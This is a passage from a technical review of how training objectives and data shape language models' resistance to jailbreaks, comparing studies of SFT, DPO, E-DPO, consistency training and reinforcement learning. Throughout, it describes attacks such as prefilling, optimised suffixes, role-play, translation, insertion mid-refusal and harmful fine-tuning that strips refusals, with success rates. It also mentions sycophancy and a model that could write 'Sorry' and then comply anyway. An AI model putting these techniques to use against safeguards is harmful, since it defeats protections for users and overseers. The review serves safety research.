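where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Giving one refusal a weight of 10 adds the same term to this sum as putting ten copies of that refusal in the training set. The weight belongs to the objective and the copies belong to the data, yet on average they push the model in the same direction. The two runs can still differ in detail, because one heavily weighted example causes a single large step, while ten copies cause ten small steps at different moments.

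Adding examples can do what extra weight does, but the reverse isn't true. If the training set has no past-tense requests, there is no $\ell_i$ for a weight to multiply, so extra weight can't replace the missing examples.

Developers can roughly reproduce even weights on single tokens by changing the data. To make the first words of a refusal count for more, they can add copies of the refusal that stop after those words. Penalties on harmful answers are harder to reproduce this way, because adding copies of good answers makes harmful ones less likely only indirectly.

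Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because the model writes its own training answers. Leaving out the KL term, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In reinforcement learning, each answer the model generates acts like an SFT example weighted by its reward. A different objective produces a different model after the first step, and that model generates different answers for the next step. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, a batch of eight answers contains at least one harmful answer 94% of the time. Once compliance falls to 1%, only about 8% of batches do, so successful training gradually leaves fewer harmful answers to learn from. But the model doesn't generate new prompts. If nobody includes requests in Zulu, reinforcement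 learning leaves the same gap as SFT.

Training data includes the answers that the model learns to imitate as well as the prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) keeps the SFT loss and the harmful requests the same but replaces stock refusals with explanations, written by an instruction-tuned model, of why each request is harmful.

A fair test of the objective would therefore start every run from the same model and use the same prompts, good answers and bad answers. To test the data as well, researchers need four runs, one for each combination of old or new objective with old or new data. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time when both are old, 40% with only the new objective, 20% with only the new data and 5% with both. The new objective then lowers the success rate by 10 points on the old data and 15 on the new, while the new data lower it by 30 points under the old objective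 and 35 under the new. There is no single correct way to divide the total drop of 45 points between the objective and the data, but the four figures show how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

Researchers also have to compare models that have learned about equally well, since a model that has barely changed will have kept most of its old behaviour. They need repeated runs too, because Chang and colleagues found that chance variation in pretraining could reverse the ranking of two recipes. A comparison of two objectives on one base model has the same weakness.

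### Six objectives on harmless data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to vary only the objective. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary material, including school mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions on engineering, law and cybersecurity. Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the experiment tests which objective best preserves existing safety training. A different objective may be better at instilling it.

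Every run used the same learning rate and stopped after a set number of training tokens. The team then tried five simple jailbreaks, including role play and translation into Zulu. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over the attacks and the training lengths. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines a DPO-like comparison of the preferred and rejected answers with ordinary log loss on the preferred answer.

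| Objective | What changed besides the loss | ASR, mathematics | ASR, engineering | ASR, law | ASR, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| SFT with a KL term | Nothing | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| DPO | Unsafe answers added as the rejected ones | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | Unsafe answers added as the rejected ones | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
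| Conditional fine-tuning | A control marker before each prompt | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | Half the prompts ask for bad behaviour | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objectives gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens and began to diverge at about 200,000. They also report that vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO and much more slowly under ORPO and the KL term. They conclude that at larger scales the objective becomes "a primary driver of adversarial robustness".

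The reported averages do not fit that conclusion well. On the mathematics data, training with the KL term has the highest ASR of the six objectives, and SFT has the second lowest. The KL models would be unlikely to end up with the highest average if they began level with the others and became vulnerable more slowly. On each of the other three datasets, the best and worst objectives differ by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and each figure has a margin of ±1.7 to 1.9 points.

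The KL result may be weak evidence about KL terms in general. The term's weight was only 0.001, so even a large drift, such as a KL divergence of 10, would add just 0.01 to the loss. The paper's formula also subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift, but this is probably a notation error. However, the SFT models shifted measurably on a set of personality questions and the KL models did not, so the term may have had some effect on the models without protecting them against jailbreaks.

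Only two comparisons in the table come close to changing the loss alone. One is SFT with and without the KL term. The other is DPO against ORPO, which both learned from pairs with unsafe rejected answers. ORPO's rate was 2.3 points lower than DPO's on the mathematics data, slightly lower on law and cybersecurity, and 0.6 points higher on engineering. This is some evidence that log loss on the preferred answer helps keep a model close to its original behavior.

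But the model also learned less with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems with an ASR of 8.7%, while the inoculation model solved 73.5% with an ASR of 9.3%. Part of ORPO's advantage could come from changing the model less. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy would help settle this.

The team repeated the mathematics runs on four other models. After 25,000 tokens, the results clustered by model, and clusters by objective began to appear only at 400,000 tokens. For a short round of fine-tuning, the choice of starting model seems to matter more than the choice of loss, which is roughly what we would expect from the pretraining explanation.

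### A safer prompt for the reference model

Su and colleagues made a much narrower change. They took a public SFT model and a public preference dataset and ran ordinary DPO. They then ran E-DPO, the DPO form of their E-RLHF method. On harmful requests, the reference model's prompt begins with a reminder to follow community guidelines and ethical standards. The trained model still receives the original request. The loss becomes

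$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}\right)\right]$$

where $x'$ is the request with the reminder if it is harmful, and the unchanged request otherwise.

In this form, the change shifts the starting point for each harmful pair. Suppose the reference model prefers refusal by 4 to 1 on the plain request and by 19 to 1 after the reminder. In ordinary DPO, the two logarithms cancel at the start of training. In E-DPO, their difference starts at $\log 4-\log 19$, or about −1.56. The trained model has to raise its odds of refusing almost fivefold to reach the point where DPO begins, so the step size shrinks later than it does in DPO.

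The fall in average ASR mentioned earlier, from 42.00% with DPO to 36.95% with E-DPO, was on HarmBench. ASR fell for every attack there, by between 1.75 and 10.5 points. DPO itself had lowered the HarmBench average about half as much, from 44.47% to 42.00%. On the first 100 requests in AdvBench, the average fell from 28.40% with DPO to 20.89% with E-DPO. E-DPO scored slightly lower on a helpfulness test, 6.6 against 6.8 out of 10.

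It is less obvious whether this is a change of objective. The trained model saw the same prompts and answers in both runs, and only a number inside the loss differed. But that number depended on two new inputs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels of which prompts were harmful and a reminder that somebody had to write. Su and colleagues varied both and got the following average ASRs on HarmBench, compared with 42.00% for DPO.

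| Theme of the reminder | Added to harmful prompts only | Added to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible and ethical answers | 41.90% | 42.89% |
| Safety and well-being | 40.46% | 44.78% |
| Safety and legality | 38.63% | 41.36% |
| Community guidelines and ethical standards | 36.95% | 43.27% |

All four rows use the same formula, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to 5 points depending on the wording of a one-sentence reminder. The headline result comes from the best of the four, and their average of 39.5% halves the improvement. When the reminder was added to every prompt, three of the four models did worse than ordinary DPO, so much of the gain depended on the harm labels. A fifth reminder, which asked for answers both safe and helpful, lowered the average to 40.66% even when added to all prompts.

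Su and colleagues compare E-DPO to context distillation, which trains a model to answer a bare prompt as it would answer the same prompt after a useful preface. A developer could aim for the same effect through the data by having the reference model answer harmful requests with the reminder in place, then using those answers for SFT. E-DPO is best described as a change of objective that brings new data into the loss. It supports the complaint that an ordinary KL term preserves the wrong behaviour on harmful requests, but the effect is modest and depends on what the developer replaces that behaviour with.

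Two further results make E-DPO's gain look more modest. With LoRA, which trains small adapters instead of the whole network, the best reminder lowered the HarmBench average only from 40.74% to 39.00%. Placing a standard safety instruction before each conversation at test time lowered the DPO model's average from 42.00% to 35.80%, a larger drop than E-DPO achieved without the instruction. Combining E-DPO with the same instruction lowered the average further, to 30.70%.

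### Splitting one gain between examples and loss

Zhao and colleagues' new training method changed both the data and the loss, but their results allow us to roughly separate the two effects. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. They added recovery examples, in which the model has to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer. They used the split loss described earlier, with an unlearning penalty on harmful answers, and a second version of the loss added token weights.

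For Llama, the attack success rates can be set out in the order in which the parts build on one another.

| Attack | Original model | SFT with recovery examples | With the unlearning penalty | With token weights as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Optimised suffixes | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN, an automated search over role-play prompts | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
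| Attacks over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |

Training on the new examples with ordinary log loss accounted for 47.6 of the 51.3 points gained against prefilling attacks, or 93%. This is unsurprising, since a recovery example is a prefilling attack followed by the right answer. The same training accounted for 77% of the gain against optimised suffixes and 56% against AutoDAN. The changes to the loss accounted for the rest, so their share was larger for attacks that looked less like the added data. On the smaller Gemma model, SFT lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 19.0% to 15.6%, and the new loss lowered it further to 10.3%.

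The parts are less separable than these percentages suggest. The SFT column reflects 400 more refusals and ten passes of training as well as the recovery examples. The next column also adds data, because the unlearning penalty needs whole harmful answers, which Zhao and colleagues generated with a deliberately jailbroken copy of each model. SFT used only the openings of those answers, as context for its recovery examples, so two methods can share a training file and still learn from different parts of it.

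In a separate comparison that better isolates the effect of the recovery examples, the team trained models by several methods with and without them. For each method, the model trained with the examples resisted prefilling much better. Models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the prefilled opening got longer. DPO gained less from the examples than SFT, which rewards refusal directly. This interaction, which a four-way design can reveal, fits the criticism that DPO stops raising the probability of the refusal once the harmful answer has lost enough probability.

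The direct comparison of DPO with SFT is weaker evidence. Prefilling worked on 21.0% of requests with the DPO model and 7.1% with the SFT model. The SFT model's training data included recovery examples, but it is unclear from the results whether the DPO model's did too, so the gap may partly reflect the data. For suffix attacks and for AutoDAN, the success rates on the two models differed by no more than about one percentage point.

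Zhao and colleagues suggest that every method did poorly against attacks over several turns because the training set had no long conversations. On Llama, the best method prevented only about seven more successes than no training, out of 94 conversations. But on Gemma, the version with token weights lowered the success rate to 34.7%, compared with 50.5% for SFT, although neither had long conversations to learn from. The Gemma test had just 68 conversations, so the difference is about 11 of them. If the difference holds up, a better loss can sometimes help a model learn to resist a kind of attack that its training examples don't include.

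All of these figures are limited because the team generated the suffix and AutoDAN attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. An attacker who could search for new attacks after the training would probably do better, and the ranking might change.

### Training on the model's own answers

A comparison from May 2026 did let the attacker adapt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues) studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbroken request as it already responds to the plain one. They paired 100 harmful requests with role-play jailbreak versions of them and trained on these pairs in two ways.

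In the imitation version, the model first answers the plain request, normally with a refusal. SFT then trains it to give that fixed answer to the jailbroken request. In the on-policy version, the model answers the jailbroken request itself, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token of the answer as if it had been a reply to the plain request. The penalty on token $y_t$ is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid a(x),y_{<t}\big)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big)$$

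where $a(x)$ is the jailbroken request and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. If the model gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 0.9 and the frozen copy gives it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.5. If the model gives the first word of a refusal 0.05 and the frozen copy gives it 0.9, the penalty is about −2.9, so training makes that word more likely.

The sum of these penalties, averaged over the model's own answers, is a KL divergence between two models given different prompts. Su and colleagues used the same technique when they added a reminder for the reference model alone. Here, though, the safer prompt is the request without its disguise, and the method uses no preference labels or separate reward.

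The comparison is unusually close because both versions start from the same model, use the same 100 pairs and learn only from how that model already handles plain requests, not from a human or a stronger model.

Imitation and on-policy training performed nearly equally on a fixed set of new role-play jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests before training, and afterwards on at most 4.1% with imitation and 1.1% with on-policy training. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests.

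| Model | Before training | Imitation | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% (10.3 to 26.3) | 0.0% (0.0 to 4.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% (6.7 to 20.8) | 1.2% (0.2 to 6.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% (0.0 to 4.4) | 0.0% (0.0 to 4.4) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. For the two Qwen models they do not overlap, which makes this the clearest difference between training methods in any of these experiments. The paper gives other averages for imitation elsewhere, including 13% and 5%, but on-policy training does better in every version. The difference was barely visible with the fixed attacks.

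The tie on gpt-oss-20b means little, because imitation had severely damaged that model. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model in that state can't give an attacker much useful help either. With on-policy training instead, it scored 88.4%. The "minimal" degradation in the paper's title doesn't hold for every model. On the same problems, Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2% with on-policy training and to 57.4% with imitation.

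Han and colleagues credit the result to training on the model's current answers, but several other settings also differed. Imitation used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain some of the damage to general ability. On Qwen3-4B, imitation made five passes over one fixed answer per prompt, or 500 answers counting repeats. On-policy training made 18 passes with eight new answers per prompt each time, or 14,400 answers. A better control would repeat imitation at the lower learning rate, with eight newly sampled refusals per prompt on each pass. If the attacker still broke 17% of the requests, the extra answers alone would not explain the difference between the two methods.

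The same team also compared the methods on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's wrong answer, using runs that were closer in length. Each method made one pass over the prompts, with four answers per prompt for on-policy training and one for imitation. The models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after imitation and 8.1% after on-policy training. This makes it less likely that the number of passes alone explains the jailbreak result.

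However, the objective does not account for the whole gain, because on-policy training also produces new examples. These show the model how to continue after its own mistakes, whereas the imitation data contain only finished refusals. The attacker also began from role-play prompts of the same type as the training pairs, so the experiment shows resistance only to new prompts of a familiar kind. It gives no evidence about ciphers, suffixes or rare languages, none of which appear in the 100 pairs.

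### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Full reinforcement learning adds a reward. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared it with SFT on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Both methods used STAR-1, a safety dataset with reasoning distilled from the model DeepSeek-R1.

In Jia and colleagues' SFT runs, the safety gain varied widely even though the loss was fixed. SFT on STAR-1 raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same data raised the score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture and different pretraining, by only 0.02. Granite's higher starting score doesn't fully explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model overtook it after training. Jia and colleagues think that STAR-1 suits models descended from the one that generated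 it. They found that the DeepSeek model already gave the least likely tokens in the dataset higher probability than Granite did, which supports their explanation but doesn't establish it.

The choice of dataset also mattered. Of three safety datasets tried on the DeepSeek model, only STAR-1 improved the score in every harm category. SafeChain lowered the score for explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49. Even with the loss held constant, the results depended heavily on the training examples and the model.

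Jia and colleagues then replaced SFT with a form of reinforcement learning that includes a KL penalty. On the DeepSeek model, SFT improved safety considerably and barely changed the score on a mathematics competition, while reinforcement learning improved both. They report larger and more consistent safety gains from reinforcement learning across models and benchmarks. Most of their tests used directly harmful or provocative questions, so the results are better evidence about ordinary refusal than about resistance to a determined attacker.

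The two methods used the same prompts but different guidance. SFT trained models to copy reasoning written by another model, which may have suited Granite badly. Reinforcement learning let each model keep its own style and used a reward to score its output, including the reasoning. That reward adds information about what counts as safe. Reinforcement learning's advantage could come from the objective, from answers that fit the model better, or from a good reward, and the experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

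*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that plain SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning on new cases when it has suitable data, although several earlier studies outside safety had concluded that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises. If the same is true of refusals, part of the apparent failure of the imitation loss in the experiments of Han and of Jia would be due to too little variety in the training answers. Nobody seems to have tested this with an adaptive attacker.

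### The effects side by side

The WildJailbreak experiments described earlier kept the SFT loss fixed and changed only the data, which lowered the success rate of their main attacks from 71.0% to 1.7%. None of the changes of loss described below had nearly as large an effect on fixed attacks. However, the comparison favours data, because the WildJailbreak baseline had no safety examples, while most of the models below had already learned to refuse. The largest effect credited to a training method was against attackers who could adapt, but that method also generated its own training answers.

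| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Six objectives, four of them with altered prompts or added unsafe answers | Starting model, task data, number of tokens, learning rate | ASR from 6.8% to 11.5% on mathematics data; spread of 0.5 to 1.6 points on the other datasets |
| Su and colleagues | The reference model's prompt on harmful requests | Starting model, preference pairs, the rest of the DPO loss | 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench; 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench |
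| Zhao and colleagues, data | SFT on refusals and recovery examples, against no further training | Starting model (Llama 3 8B) | Prefilling 54.7% to 7.1%; suffixes 30.7% to 14.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, loss | Unlearning penalty and token weights, with harmful answers to penalise | Starting model, harmful requests, refusals | Prefilling 7.1% to 3.4%; suffixes 14.3% to 9.3% |
| Han and colleagues | Imitation of fixed refusals, against scoring of the model's own answers; also learning rate and number of answers | Starting model, 100 prompt pairs, method of attack | Adaptive ASR 16.9% to 0.0% and 12.0% to 1.2% on two models; no difference on a third |
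| Jia and colleagues, starting model | DeepSeek distilled model, against Granite | SFT loss, STAR-1 data | Safety score up by 0.39, against 0.02 |
| Jia and colleagues, objective | SFT, against reinforcement learning with a reward | Starting model, STAR-1 as the source of training data | Larger and steadier safety gains with reinforcement learning |

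## Why safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer

Zhao and colleagues got most of their protection against prefilling from recovery examples, which compensate for shallow alignment. People who blame the training objective for jailbreak susceptibility and people who blame the data both cite shallow alignment as evidence, and some researchers trace it to pretraining instead.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 requests, then gave these answers to both versions of each model one token at a time. At each position $k$ they measured

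$$D_k = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request and $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that position. A large $D_k$ means that training after pretraining changed the model's prediction of the next token at that point. $D_k$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

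The team also tested how little it takes to make a base model look safe. They started each answer with a few words of refusal, let the base model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
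| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a writer who begins by declining rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening phrases more likely. The chat models had clearly learned such phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

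The weakness of this shortcut is easiest to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model would look safe in tests that only send it requests. But an attacker who supplies the first token gets the rest 90% of the time. On Llama 2 7B Chat, prefilling attacks, which supply the start of the answer, succeeded 42.1% of the time with five harmful tokens and 57.0% with forty.

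Other attacks can exploit the same weakness without the attacker writing any part of the answer. Algorithms that search for prompt suffixes usually optimize for an agreeable opening, because it is an easier target than a complete harmful answer. Resampling will sometimes produce an answer that, by chance, doesn't open with a refusal.

### Why ordinary training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues give separate explanations for SFT and RLHF. In SFT, a model imitates answers people have written, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost nothing for the reward to penalise.

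The explanation for SFT is missing data, but the one for RLHF is harder to classify. The reward formula would penalise a harmful continuation if one came up, but the objective averages over the model's own answers, which no longer include any. One can blame either the objective for this averaging or the data for lacking harmful openings.

### Adding the missing examples

Qi and colleagues tested a repair that changes only the data. They collected 256 triplets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to give the refusal straight after the request half the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. For the stop-sign request, an example of the second kind would name a tool or two, then break off and decline. The loss was ordinary log loss on the refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless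 instructions with answers the model itself had written.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Optimised suffixes, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points. Recovery examples helped less against suffixes, possibly because a suffix affects more than the opening of the answer. It stays in the prompt and may keep making compliance more likely after the model has had a chance to recover.

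This before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the harmful openings with the effect of some extra refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same 256 requests and refusals, with the same log loss. In the first copy's training data, the refusal came straight after the request. In the second's, it came after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When they then supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time on the first copy and 3.8% on the second.

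This is the best evidence that missing data can explain shallow alignment, at least under SFT. The two copies differed only in the text before the refusal. The extra plain refusals seem to have given no protection against prefilling.

The protection weakened as the supplied text grew. With 100 harmful tokens, twice as many as in training, attacks on the second copy succeeded 20.9% of the time. Developers who use recovery examples may therefore need to include long ones.

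### Protecting the opening with a different loss

Qi and colleagues also tried changing the objective to solve a different problem, which is that anyone who can fine-tune a shallowly aligned model can quickly undo its refusals. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens changed most.

Their alternative loss multiplies the usual gradient on each token by

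$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly the loss holds position $t$ in place. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after them. Once a token has become 2.7 times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.24 in the early positions but still 0.95 in the later ones.

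After full fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% with ordinary SFT and 4.6% with the new loss. The data were identical, so the objective can matter a great deal. The new loss's effect on useful tasks varied. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama's accuracy was 37.4% with the new loss and 41.7% with ordinary SFT, while Gemma lost no accuracy.

The new loss protects the first few tokens, on which alignment depends, but it leaves alignment shallow, so there is little reason to expect it to stop prefilling attacks. It is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune with a different loss. The model trained on the recovery examples also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

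### A proof that blames the objective

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, so better optimisation would not remove it. Young's version of that objective is to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $\text{Harm}(y)$ scores a complete answer from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. This is RLHF with a penalty for harm as its only reward and the base model as the reference model.

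The argument begins with $h_t$, the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens, assuming the model writes the rest. Each new token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the average of $h_t$ over the model's possible choices for token $t$ equals $h_{t-1}$. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

Suppose a model opens with compliance 30% of the time and with refusal otherwise. An opening refusal never leads to harm. After a compliant opening, there is one later point where the model switches to refusing 10% of the time and otherwise finishes a fully harmful answer. The forecast probability of a fully harmful answer starts at 0.27. It moves to 0 if the model opens with refusal and to 0.9 if it opens with compliance. After a compliant opening, the later choice moves it from 0.9 to 0 or 1.

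Young then shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance, taken over the possible tokens at position $t$, measures how much the choice of token affects the forecast. If every likely token leaves the forecast unchanged, that position contributes nothing. Suppose each choice in the example has a single parameter, its log-odds. The gradient for the opening is then $0.3\times0.7\times0.9 = 0.189$, and the gradient for the later choice is $0.3\times0.9\times0.1 = 0.027$, one seventh as large.

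If the first $k$ tokens completely determine how harmful an answer is, the forecast stops moving after them and the gradient at every later position is exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. A softer result covers less extreme cases. The gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to the square root of

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

which measures how much that position typically moves the forecast. For small $\lambda$, and if each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. This would produce the curve that Qi and colleagues measured, provided that the first few tokens usually settle whether an answer is harmful.

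The gradient after the first $k$ tokens is exactly zero only if those tokens fully determine harm, which is a very strong condition. Language models normally give every continuation some probability, so the condition holds only if the scoring ignores everything after those tokens. A judge who gives a lower score to an answer that breaks off and refuses would leave some gradient at later positions, as in the example.

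That gradient may still be too small to help much. If we ignore the KL term and assume gradient descent updates both log-odds at the same rate, compliant openings can fall from 30% to 1% while the chance of turning back rises only from 10% to about 16%. By then both gradients have shrunk more than twentyfold because the model rarely opens with compliance. An attacker who supplies the compliant opening would succeed about 84% of the time. This result supports Qi and colleagues' explanation for RLHF and does not depend on a harm horizon.

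### The penalty needs data

Young's remedy adds a term that rewards the model for recovering at any point in an answer:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$R$ is a set of tokens that might begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". $Q$ is a distribution of harmful partial answers, $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, weakens the penalty at later positions. Beyond the harm horizon, the best possible model's log-odds of recovery are $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ higher than the base model's. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, an increase of 5 brings this to about 60%. If it would recover once in a million times, reaching even odds takes an increase of 13.8, and such a large change may damage other abilities.

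The penalty also depends on words rather than behaviour. A model could learn to write "Sorry" and then give the harmful answer anyway, so a developer would still have to check the rest of the answer.

The distribution $Q$ matters most for the dispute between objective and data because it is training data, even though it appears inside the objective. Ordinary RLHF averages over the model's own answers, while the new term averages over $Q$, which contains harmful openings that somebody has to supply.

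Young presents the penalty as a theoretical justification for recovery examples, but also concludes that deeper alignment requires a changed objective, "not better optimization or more data". That may be true of more data of the usual kind, but not of data in general, because Lyu and colleagues got much deeper refusals by using different examples with an unchanged log loss. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns training on a model's own answers and does not cover SFT. But recovery examples can have much of the same effect as the recovery penalty, just as a developer can replace a weight with copies of an example.

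Young's paper is mathematical and contains no experiments. In a real network, all positions share parameters, so training that changes the opening of an answer will also shift predictions later in the answer. Young makes the testable prediction that these shifts will not make the model any more likely to recover from a harmful start.

To test this prediction, researchers could give a base model and its chat version the same harmful openings and compare how often each one recovers. Qi and colleagues have already measured this for one chat model. When they prefilled 40 harmful tokens, Llama 2 7B Chat still avoided giving a harmful answer 43% of the time. If its base model avoids harmful answers much less often after the same openings, safety training taught some recovery and the prediction is wrong.

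### The habit of continuing

Lyu and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first words to the pretrained network. A model that predicts one token at a time tends to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. This keeps ordinary answers coherent and also lets a base model finish a refusal once it has the first few words, so safety training has little left to teach it about the rest.

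The effect follows from log loss, whose gradient on a token's own score before the softmax is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.1, the gradient is 0.9. If a later word has probability 0.95, the gradient is 0.05, or 18 times smaller. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradients in DPO break down into similar terms, so training with either loss should mostly change the opening.

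Their theorem assumes that the base model gives each later token in the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of its predictions at those positions is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and stays small through a limited number of small training steps. On the 256 triplets, the average probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both harmful answers and refusals, but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, so the bound no longer implies that the gradient is small.

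Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption. They point out that a probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many words would fit. That is fair, but the gradient on a token's score at 0.5 is still more than half of what it is at 0.1. Predictability probably explains some, but perhaps not all, of the difference between early and late positions.

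If the habit of continuing is the cause, a model should also be vulnerable in the middle of a refusal. The team tested this by cutting off a finished refusal at a random point, adding a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. This insertion attack needs the same access to the answer as prefilling. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, so even a long refusal did not ensure that the model would keep refusing.

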